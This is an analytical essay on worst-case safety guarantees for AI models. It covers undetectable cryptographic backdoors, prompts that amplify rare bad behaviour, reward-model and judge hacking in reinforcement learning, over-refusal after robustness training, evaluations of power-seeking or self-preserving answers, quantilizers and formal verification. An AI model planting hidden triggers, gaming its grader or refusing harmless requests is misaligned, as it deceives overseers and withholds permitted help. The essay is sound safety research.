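Adding inputs that cannot occur gives the adversary more options, but it can also make the uncertainty set easier to search, because the difficulty of a search depends on the set's shape as well as its size. In the linear problems of robust optimization, filling in the gaps of an irregular set leaves the worst case unchanged and can make it far easier to calculate. If an exhaustive search of the larger set finds no failure, the original set contains none either.

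Christiano argues that allowing the adversary a wider range of "attacks" can make a much shorter proof of safety possible. An adversary needs only one bad input to refute a claim of safety, but the most direct proof of safety lists and checks every input, which makes it impossibly long.

For example, suppose a system calculates $a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are both copies of the same input $z$, which lies between 0 and 1. The true result is always 0. If we relax the problem by letting the adversary choose $a$ and $b$ separately, the worst case is easy to find, because $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ give the largest result, 1. But if any result above 0.5 counts as a failure, the system fails the relaxed test even though it is safe.

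The developer can remove the false alarm by dividing the range of $z$ into four equal parts and checking each separately. Within each part, $a$ and $b$ differ by at most 0.25, so the system passes all four checks, which together cover the infinitely many values of $z$. But if a system has 100 inputs that each need dividing into four, there are $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$, combinations to check.

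Developers can also train the model to pass the relaxed test, which is easiest if the model satisfies the requirement by a wide margin. Christiano's first requirement for pseudo-inputs is, in effect, that such training remains possible. If the relaxed set contains too many impossible inputs, the model may have to give up useful behaviour to avoid failures that would never have happened. The norm balls around harmful requests pose a similar problem because they also contain harmless requests.

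### The model that refuses everything

Many guarantees over all inputs have a trivial solution. A chat assistant that answers every message with "I can't help with that" never explains how to make a nerve agent or recommends thalidomide. Hubinger explicitly accepts a model's failure to do anything interesting.

Such guarantees still have value, but a developer has to report useful performance along with them. The same problem also suggests a practical design in which a simple, trusted checker releases a model's answer only when it can establish that the answer is safe, and otherwise replaces it with a refusal. The guarantee then depends on the checker and holds for any input and any model. The drawback is the refusals, and whether the protection justifies them is a separate question.

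Refusing to answer is not always safe, because inaction can also cause harm. If someone writes that a child has swallowed a bottle of tablets, an assistant that declines to answer may cause a death. So may a system that controls a ventilator if it fails to act. The failure condition for such uses has to include harmful inaction, and there may then be no safe default.

### Backdoors that no test can find

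Several theorems limit what anyone can guarantee, and their assumptions matter as much as their conclusions. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly builds in a backdoor that lets anyone with the secret key get an application approved by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

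One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if so, gives the answer the key holder wants. On all other inputs, it behaves exactly like the original. Without the key, finding even one input on which the two classifiers differ would require forging a signature. The trigger is hard to find, as with the RSA-2048 model, but here the key holder can already produce it.

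The signature construction can put a backdoor into any classifier, but the backdoor is hidden only from testers who can do no more than submit inputs and see the answers. Someone who reads the program might notice the signature check. In a second construction, the company runs the agreed training method correctly and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this backdoor stays hidden even from people who have the complete model and its training data. Their proof covers a simple training method based on random features, and they give a preliminary version for networks with one hidden layer.

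The second construction, where it applies, severely limits certificates. Suppose an honest training method always produces robust classifiers, and no efficient test can distinguish them from backdoored ones, in which every input has an adversarial example nearby. An efficient certifier that never approves a backdoored classifier must then reject nearly all of the honest ones too, since otherwise it would distinguish the two.

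The theorem assumes a malicious trainer, so it does not apply directly to a company that trains its own model honestly. It also leaves several defences open:

- A customer can supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the training followed the agreed method. This is expensive and does not help if the customer also relies on the company to design the method.
- Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor if the customer knows roughly how large the secret alterations are. A company that knows about the noise can plan for it.
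- Further training might be expected to remove a backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature version survives it.

These results also depend on unproven assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 could undermine backdoors that use older signatures, but a trainer can switch to a post-quantum scheme. The construction based on random features assumes that lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors or nearby points in a regular grid, are hard. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, reviewed Anthropic's new results on these problems in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic had reported no better attacks by ordinary computers on the mainstream lattice systems, and some of its results strengthen the theory behind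 lattice systems without special algebraic structure. The assumption that lattice problems are hard therefore still looks reasonable.

For alignment, the main lesson is that testing inputs and inspecting the finished model can both fail, even if the tester is very capable. The theorem does not address whether ordinary training would ever produce a check as well hidden as these.

### Prompting out rare behaviour

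Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that if a model has any nonzero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompts will make that behaviour likely, and longer prompts can make it more likely.

Their proof treats the model as a mixture. A badly behaved component has a small weight $w$, and a well-behaved one has the rest. Reading a prompt changes these weights in the same way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. If a typical sentence from the bad component multiplies its odds by about $e^{\beta}$, then after $k$ such sentences the odds are about

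$$\frac{w}{1-w}\,e^{\beta k}.$$

With $w$ at one in a million and $\beta = 1$, 14 sentences make the bad component slightly more likely than the good one, and 19 raise its probability to about 99%. If training reduces $w$ a thousandfold, an attacker needs only seven more sentences. This explains well why long role-play prompts work, and why making bad behaviour rarer may give little protection.

Besides a nonzero probability of bad behaviour, the result requires a long enough prompt and two components that stay distinguishable, so that each bad sentence is further evidence for the bad component. A model that ignores its prompt and produces a harmful sentence with a probability of one in a million each time does not meet this last condition, and no prompt can increase its probability of harm. The result also does not cover behaviour whose probability is exactly zero. A developer can achieve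 zero probability for simple outputs, for instance by blocking a particular token at the last step, but dangerous knowledge has too many possible forms for this to work.

The theorem covers only the model itself, so an external checker can still stop the harmful output. An attacker also may not be able to find the prompt, even though it exists. The proof builds the prompt from sentences typical of the bad component. These are easy to write if the component is an insulting style, but the RSA-2048 model behaves badly only when the prompt contains the factors, so the attacker would need to know them.

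### An argument from incompleteness

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, tries to derive a universal limit from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which some mathematical truths cannot be proved from a given set of rules. Vassilev defines alignment as processing acceptable prompts and blocking unacceptable ones, and concludes that every policy will let some adversarial prompts through.

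The proof does not establish this. It takes an unacceptable prompt $x$ and considers the statement that every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$. For a large enough $n$, some statements of this kind are true but the checker cannot prove them. These statements are about program length, not whether a prompt is harmful, and a filter can block $x$ without proving them. For example, a one-line program can perfectly enforce a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb".

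The proof uses a program that goes through the unacceptable prompts one by one. This assumes there is already a way to identify those prompts, which is part of what the proof is supposed to rule out.

Vassilev gives a second version for systems with a maximum prompt length. Such systems have finitely many possible prompts, so a table could in principle list the right decision for each. The table would be too large for anyone to build or check, but that limit is practical and doesn't follow from incompleteness. Vassilev's advice to keep looking for new attacks and updating the policy is sensible even without the theorem.

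Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program ever produces a given output. But developers only need to settle this for one model, and they can choose a design that makes the proof easier.

### Specifications and the cost of checking them

Formal verification is meant to provide such a proof, and Shah raised two objections to it in his exchange with Christiano. The first is that a proof needs a specification, an exact statement of what the system must never do, and much of the difficulty of alignment is that nobody can write one. Daniel Ziegler told Filan that training has a similar problem, because it is often hard to tell whether a system's action was good.

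Christiano granted that specification looks like the more serious obstacle and suggested partial solutions. One is to use a slow, trusted model of a human overseer as the specification and prove that a fast model never does anything the slow one would reject. The slow model would not be needed after deployment, so its speed would matter less. A trusted model of a person could also be the starting point for a series of stronger overseers, each helping to verify the next. Both ideas depend on the trusted model, whose judgement would have to be reliable on every input.

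Shah's other objection was that most verification methods assume such a specification can be queried quickly and without limit. He expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and the ratio to get worse in more complex environments. Christiano replied that verification may add little to the total work if a small change can make almost any model satisfy the required property, while the main task takes nearly all of the model's capacity. Shah agreed that his objection was therefore not a clear obstruction.

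The reply is correct for properties such as never producing a particular token. It is much less certain for properties such as "never deceives its overseers", which may be as complicated as the behaviour they restrict. The reply also doesn't resolve Shah's more general doubt, which is that it would be hard to know whether a method had found every dangerous input.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a more systematic approach with three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof people can check. The proof can cover each plan the system proposes, and need not explain a neural network's inner workings. The system then carries out only plans with a valid proof and otherwise falls back on a safe default. This works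 like the checker in the refusal example, but with a much more ambitious definition of harm.

Critics mostly doubt the world model. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has rules and data detailed enough to make it a strong guarantee about complex parts of the physical world, such as the human body. Advocates can answer that engineers already rely on simplified models of bridges and aircraft, and that a model may include its own uncertainty. This answer is strongest where the relevant physics is well understood, and weaker for a chat assistant, whose effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers. Better automatic provers speed up the proof but do not supply the world model or the specification.

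A world model of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, for example, would probably have assumed an isolated network, because the testers believed the network was isolated. A proof based on that world model could have been valid without ruling out the break-ins. Proving that the actual network configuration blocked outside connections would have been more useful, and the proof would have concerned a far simpler system than the AI model.

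## Sets of distributions and limits on failure probability

A guarantee over all inputs gives an input that nobody will ever send the same weight as one sent every minute, while average performance can look good despite a rare disaster. Several targets lie between these extremes. An ambiguity set allows for errors in estimating how common each input is, and a probability limit allows some failures but caps their share. Developers can test these targets much more easily than a guarantee over all inputs, but how much protection the targets give depends on who or what selects the inputs.

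### Reweighting the observed cases

Let $P$ be the distribution of the examples that developers have collected. An ambiguity set contains every distribution $Q$ within a chosen divergence of $P$, where a divergence measures how much two distributions differ. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{P_i},$$

which is zero only if the two are the same. Instead of the average loss under $P$, developers then minimize the largest average loss under any $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \le \varepsilon$. The worst $Q$ multiplies the share of each case $i$ by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss $L_i$:

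$$Q_i \propto P_i\, e^{L_i/\lambda}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is set so that the divergence equals the radius $\varepsilon$. In an example where an assistant has three types of conversation and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is about 4.6.

| Conversation | Loss | Observed share | Share in the worst distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 90% | 82% |
| Difficult | 1 | 9% | 10% |
| Dangerous | 10 | 1% | 8% |

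The dangerous conversations become eight times as common, and the average loss rises from 0.19 to 0.90. At a radius of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, the worst distribution contains only dangerous conversations.

Bertsimas and colleagues note that divergences of this kind are closely related to statistical tests, which gives one way to choose the radius. For 1,000 independent conversations of three types, the usual 95% test allows a divergence of about 0.003. A radius of 0.1 therefore covers changes much larger than sampling error, such as a moderate change in who uses the assistant. But developers can't learn from the data how large that change will be.

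A KL ball includes distributions in which rare cases are much more common than in the data. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a type of conversation that made up one in a million can rise to 1.2%. But a type that never occurred in the data has a share of zero in every distribution in the ball, however large the radius.

### WARDEN

Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to language models in a method called WARDEN. It keeps the embedding-space attacks of continuous adversarial training but changes how the losses are combined. Instead of averaging them equally, it minimizes the worst average over a KL ball around each batch of training examples. Leaving out a small term for numerical stability, the worst average equals

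$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big\{\lambda\varepsilon + \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[e^{L/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

This turns a search over distributions into a search for a single number, $\lambda$, so the extra computation is small. A large $\lambda$ gives the examples almost equal weights, while a small one concentrates training on the hardest examples. One variant recalculates the best $\lambda$ at every step, and another learns it gradually along with the model's parameters.

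The table compares models trained with and without the reweighting. "Helpful data" means that training also included ordinary helpful conversations.

| Model | Helpful data | $\lambda$ | Average attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | No | Recalculated | 44.12% → 20.63% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Zephyr-7B | No | Recalculated | 22.62% → 12.13% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | Learned | 6.25% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
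| Llama-3-8B | Yes | Recalculated | 6.25% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |

On Mistral-7B, average attack success fell by more than half, although the rate for one of the two automated attacks fell only from 25% to 15%. The model lost almost none of its usefulness. The result for Zephyr-7B is much less attractive, because the model answered only 19 of 40 simple harmless requests. On Llama-3-8B, the learned $\lambda$ caused the over-refusal mentioned earlier, but the recalculated $\lambda$ did not.

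The reweighting also matters less than the method it is added to. Mistral-7B had an attack success rate of 10% when trained with helpful conversations but no reweighting, and 20% when trained with WARDEN but no helpful conversations. With both, the rate was between 5% and 6%.

On Mistral-7B, the attack success rate was lowest when the ambiguity set had a radius of about 0.1. It rose at larger radii, probably because training then concentrated on a few extreme examples. The method of choosing $\lambda$ also mattered. Fixing it at 5 gave an attack success rate of 53.6%, which was worse than with no reweighting.

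Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to known hard examples does not guarantee protection against very different attacks. If an attacker sends only one prompt, and that prompt made up one in 1,000 of the examples, the attacker's distribution has a divergence of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ from the distribution of examples, far outside a ball of radius 0.1. If the prompt was not among the examples, the divergence is infinite.

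### All but a small share of perturbations

An ambiguity set changes the weights of whole examples. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, instead relax the requirement within the perturbation set around each example. They choose a distribution over the allowed perturbations $\delta$, such as the uniform one, and a tolerance $\rho$. A classifier $h$ is probabilistically robust at an input $x$ with label $y$ if

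$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\big[h(x+\delta) \ne y\big] \le \rho.$$

This is a chance constraint for a classifier. With $\rho = 1\%$, the classifier may be wrong on one perturbation in a hundred.

Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare perturbations cause most of the loss in nominal performance. They prove this for inputs from two normally distributed classes, with perturbations in an $\ell_2$ ball. For a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions, the loss from requiring probabilistic robustness shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any fixed $\rho$ above zero, but the loss from requiring full robustness does not shrink.

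A perturbation harms a linear classifier only to the extent that it moves the input towards the decision boundary, and in high dimensions a random perturbation moves the input very little in any given direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If a perturbation is drawn at random from a ball with that many dimensions, it has a 99% chance of moving the image towards the boundary by less than 4.2% of the radius, and only a one-in-a-million chance of moving it by more than 8.6%. An attacker can choose a perturbation that moves the image towards the boundary by the full radius.

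The condition above is hard to train for directly because its loss changes in jumps. Robey and colleagues therefore minimize the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations, known as the conditional value at risk. This average equals the highest expected loss over an ambiguity set of distributions. For $\rho = 1\%$, the set contains every distribution that makes no perturbation more than 100 times as likely as it is under the original distribution.

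They tested the method on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 to each colour value.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Pictures labelled correctly under at least 99% of random changes | Accuracy under deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |

If the changes are random, as with noise from a camera sensor, the probabilistic method is clearly the best of the three. It lowers nominal accuracy by about half a percentage point, compared with ten for adversarial training. The method is useless against a deliberate attacker, and slightly worse than ordinary training, because the attacker searches for the small share of perturbations on which the tolerance lets the model fail.

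### One in a million over a billion uses

A tolerance of 1% would be far too high for a serious failure in a widely used model. Suppose each use fails independently with a probability of one in a million. Over a billion uses, the expected number of failures is 1,000, and the chance of having none is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10^9} \approx e^{-1000},$$

which is zero for all practical purposes. To have a 99% chance of no failure in a billion uses, the failure rate must be about one in 100 billion. Showing such a rate at the 95% level by random testing alone would take about 300 billion tests without a failure.

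Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from far fewer tests. A normal test records only whether one sampled answer was bad. They instead measure each query's elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The chance of at least one bad answer to $n$ queries is then

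$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i).$$

The same average risk can be spread across queries in different ways. Every query may have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, or one query in a million may always produce one. Developers can block the dangerous query once they find it, but blocking particular queries doesn't help if they all carry the same risk.

The forecast assumes that the largest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries in a regular way:

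1. Estimate the elicitation probabilities for a test set of perhaps 1,000 queries, and keep the ten highest.
2. Convert each into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggest that the highest scores often grow in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries.
3. Fit that line and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

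For example, suppose the highest failure probability, $p$, is 0.0045% among 100 queries and 0.67% among 1,000. The tenfold increase in queries has halved $-\ln p$, from 10 to 5. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the highest probability is about 8% among 10,000 queries and 29% among 100,000. A test that sampled one answer to each of the first 100 queries would almost certainly have found no failures.

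Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, with up to 100,000 automatically generated queries for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, this share was 72%, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a company to release an unsafe model.

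They also predicted how often different system prompts, the instructions that developers give a model for a particular job, would make it choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. The average error for the worst prompt was about five percentage points. The questions were multiple-choice, so the model may behave differently in real tasks.

An estimate that is accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough to show that a release needs more protection, but not to certify a failure rate of one in 100 billion. The largest extrapolation in the experiments was about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses requires six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but over that range a small bend in the line would cause a large error.

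### Inputs that someone selects

These forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that nobody adapts them to the model. If either assumption fails, but no input becomes more than $k$ times as likely as under the expected distribution, a failure rate of $\delta$ can rise to at most $k\delta$.

With $\delta$ at one in a million and $k = 100$, the limit on the failure rate is still low, at one in 10,000. But an attacker who finds a prompt that always causes a failure can send only that prompt. If it made up one in a million expected inputs, $k$ is a million and the limit rises to 100%.

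An attacker can succeed with a prompt that usually fails. If the prompt gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, an attacker who sends it 500 times has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and only needs to be able to recognise it.

Developers can search for bad inputs themselves, but Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in ordinary use, or miss common ones because it covers the wrong kind of prompt. A company with both ordinary users and attackers therefore needs forecasts to estimate failures in ordinary use and deliberate searches to find inputs that attackers could exploit.

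### Training against a grader

The selection can also come from training rather than from an attacker. Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often another model, scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader gives some bad answers high scores, training selects those answers too. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, concludes that the trained model is in effect the grader's adversary, even if nobody intends this.

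The simplest case is to sample $N$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits a grader error that gives it the top score. The chance that the selected answer is one of these is 0.1% for $N = 10$, 63% for $N = 10{,}000$ and over 99.99% for $N = 100{,}000$. The grader is equally accurate in all three cases, so its average accuracy is of little use for estimating the chance of failure unless developers also state how strongly they select. $N$ can serve as a budget for this optimization pressure.

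But stronger selection doesn't necessarily make the answers worse. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error. If quality and error are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero, an answer with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2, and higher-scoring answers are still better on average. But if very large errors are more common than very good answers, the highest scores mostly come from errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing the score depends critically on the tail of the error distribution. With a long tail, optimizing the score can reduce true quality.

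Graders do make such large errors. According to FAR.AI, reward models, which learn to predict people's ratings, still gave high scores to gibberish even when developers updated them during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to reward apologies. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer rewrote a model's instructions so that every explanation began with a standard preamble full of keywords that the judge scored highly. Scores rose even though the preamble added no content. The same judge had agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

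A model learns to exploit a grader's error sooner if its answers trigger that error more often. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a mathematics experiment in which a language model's verdict was the only reward. One judge was designed to accept every answer that was not in the required box. Exploitation began at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. But in a run where researchers had not seeded the model with the behaviour, only 5 of 76,800 answers were of an exploitable kind, and exploitation never began. A grader's rare errors may therefore be harmless in a short training run but serious in a longer one.

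Judges in ordinary use can be exploited even without a deliberately introduced flaw. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that language models used as mathematics judges without special training are easy to exploit. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version trained further by reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence about one family of models, not a general trend.

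A more capable grader may not solve the problem. FAR.AI researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The adversary won 97% of its games, though its training used less than 14% as much computation as KataGo's. A later version still won 76% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than beating people requires.

Developers can correct the grader during training if people notice in time that the model is exploiting it. They can also remove the model's direct incentive to exploit the grader. FAR.AI rates the risk as high when a model trains on a learned grader's scores, and as low to medium when it imitates human examples or when the grader only checks the finished model. The risk returns if developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes the check.

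### Limiting how hard a system selects

Another common protection is to penalize the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\text{original probability} \times e^{\text{score}/\beta}.$$

This is the formula for the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, with the grader's score in place of the loss. It has the same weakness with rare cases, because a divergence of only 0.1 can raise an answer's probability from one in a million to 1.2%.

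Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter limit, the quantilizer. It works as follows:

1. Choose a base distribution $D$ over actions, such as the actions a person might take.
2. Rank the actions by their score, and keep the top share $q$ of the distribution, such as the top 1%.
3. Choose an action at random from that share, in proportion to its probability under $D$.

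No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $D$. Let $c(a)$ be the hidden cost of action $a$, meaning harm that the score leaves out, and let $S$ be the quantilizer's distribution. If the cost is never negative, then

$$\sum_a S(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that sampling from the top 1% causes at most 100 times the expected damage of following the base distribution. If people's usual actions cause an average of \$1 of hidden damage, the quantilizer causes at most \$100 on average. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action has no such limit. If that action had a one-in-a-billion chance under $D$, the expected damage could be a billion dollars.

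The uncertainty set here contains every non-negative cost function $c$ whose average under $D$ is at most some number $k$, and nobody has to know which one is the true one. An adversary who could pick $c$ would place all of the cost on the action whose probability had grown most. The quantilizer has the highest expected score of all strategies that keep the worst expected cost below $k/q$. Taking the best of 100 sampled actions also makes no action more than 100 times as likely, but its expected score is usually lower.

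A factor of 100 is only useful if the base distribution is very safe. A catastrophe with a probability of one in a million under $D$ has a probability of at most one in 10,000 under the quantilizer. If its probability under $D$ is 1%, the upper bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The factors can also multiply when a system makes a series of separate choices. A particular sequence of ten actions can become $100^{10}$ times as likely, so a harm that needs all ten is hardly limited. Applying the quantilizer once to complete plans avoids this, but someone then has to supply a safe distribution of complete plans.

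Quantilization's guarantee also depends on the condition that hidden effects are never beneficial. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if they can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. The hidden effects of people's actions might average zero because large benefits offset large harms, and selecting by score could keep the harms and lose the benefits. *when to use quantilization* argues that arbitrarily good or bad hidden effects are the realistic assumption for a fully general, autonomous task, since its effects may spread very far. The original condition is more plausible for a narrow task.

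Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulated games where the score differed from the true goal. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, but the goal was to move forward without falling. In all three games, systems that maximized the score did badly at the true goal, and quantilizers did better. But quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and only when they imitated the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a pinball game, the only game that met the theorem's conditions, perhaps partly because they had to learn from a limited sample of demonstrations.

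Developers can enforce the factor of 100 on the system's actions, because the system samples them itself, but not on people who write prompts. If the base distribution is a model's usual answers to the user's prompt, a jailbreak can make harmful answers common in that distribution before the quantilizer selects anything.

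## Measured costs of robustness in trained models

In the knapsack problem of Bertsimas and Sim, full protection lowers the value by 5.5%, which can be calculated from the data. No formula gives the corresponding loss for a neural network, so researchers train one model with protection and one without, then compare their nominal performance. The difference may include a loss that no method could avoid, but it also includes losses caused by flaws in current training methods.

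*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) lists four possible reasons why large classifiers are not robust: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Only the last reason would make the drawbacks of robustness temporary.

### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

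*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. As in Tramèr and Boneh's example of conflicting norms, the data have one strong feature that equals the label $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%, and $d$ weak features, each with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

If $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$, the average of the weak features has the right sign more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ is 0.03, and the uncertainty set is an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $2\eta = 0.06$. This radius is tiny compared with the natural variation of each feature, but it lets an attacker reverse the mean of every weak feature. A classifier that relies on their average is then right less than 1% of the time.

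A better classifier cannot avoid the problem. In ordinary data, the strong feature and the mean of the weak features point to different classes in 5% of inputs, and the weak features are right in those cases. Under attack, the two point to different classes in 95% of inputs, and the strong feature is right. The conflicting inputs look exactly the same in both situations, so the classifier has to treat them the same way.

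A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can afford errors on only 1% of ordinary inputs, which is a fifth of the conflicting ones. It can therefore follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of them, and under attack it is right on at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, a classifier with a standard error rate of $\delta$ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

At 96% standard accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 76%, and at 95% the limit rises to 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the strong feature. More training data would not raise these limits, because they come from the data distribution. But in this task, giving up only four points of standard accuracy, from 99% to 95%, raises the limit on robust accuracy from 19% to 95%.

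Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training against an $\ell_2$ ball improved accuracy on unaltered real images when there were few training examples, most clearly for handwritten digits, but reduced it when they trained on the full datasets.

### Photographs are far enough apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested whether standard image datasets force such a conflict. In CIFAR-10, the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220. The usual attack radius is 8/255 (about 0.031), so the balls around two images overlap only if the images are less than about 0.063 apart. Three other datasets were also separated widely enough, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images.

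If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest possible picture is perfect for every attack radius below $r$. An attacker who moves a picture by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the label stays right. The classes in Tsipras and colleagues' task have no such gap, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and normal distributions extend over all values.

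The result refutes the claim that these datasets make the trade-off inevitable. But separation is a weak property, because the $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest difference in any of the 3,072 colour values, and two unrelated photographs nearly always differ by a lot in at least one. The proof also assumes that the classifier has access to every possible picture in each class. With only the training pictures, a new photograph of a cat might be closer to a picture of a dog than to any picture of a cat. The classifier also keeps the original label throughout the ball, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues judged that attacks within the same radius had made the original label wrong for about 7% of test pictures.

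The training experiments of Yang and colleagues are more informative about where the loss arises. On CIFAR-10 test pictures, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy without an attack and 0% under attack, while adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%. But on the training pictures, the adversarially trained network was right 99.8% of the time without an attack and about 93% of the time under attack, so its robustness mostly did not carry over to new pictures.

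Methods that help networks generalise can therefore reduce the loss of accuracy. One such method is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On photographs of house numbers, with the same radius, dropout raised one robust network's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% on unaltered pictures and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% on unaltered pictures, so the robust network was still 2.6 points less accurate. The attack had only ten steps, and stronger attacks would probably lower the accuracies under attack.

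### Data, model size and computation

A robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn from a reasonable number of examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows this with its "No Free Robustness" theorem. Suppose the last of $d$ coordinates reveals the label, and the others form a corner of a hypercube that also determines the label by some fixed rule. Reading the last coordinate gives perfect accuracy, but if an attacker can change its sign, a robust classifier has to use the rule. The rule may be any function of the corners, so the label of one corner doesn't help predict the label of another, and 30 coordinates give about a billion corners.

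The example shows why robustness can need more data than accuracy does, although real images are not this arbitrary. Yang and Tsipras both report that Schmidt and colleagues had already proved a similar result for a simpler linear problem with $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

Robustness may also require larger models. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) describes a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke about fitting $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the examples, but at least $nd$ are needed to fit them smoothly, so that small changes to an input change the output only slightly. For the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. A model with enough parameters to fit the training pictures smoothly may still fail on new ones.

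Bubeck, Lee and colleagues show that computation can be an obstacle to robustness even when data are plentiful. In their task, one class consists of random bits and the other of the output of a generator that looks random to anyone who does not know the two prime factors of a certain large number. Someone who knows the factors can quickly tell the classes apart, even after changes to the input that are large in the $\ell_2$ norm. The researchers then add a coordinate that reveals the label, which makes accurate classification trivial. But an attacker can alter that coordinate, and no efficient learning algorithm can then do noticeably better than guessing.

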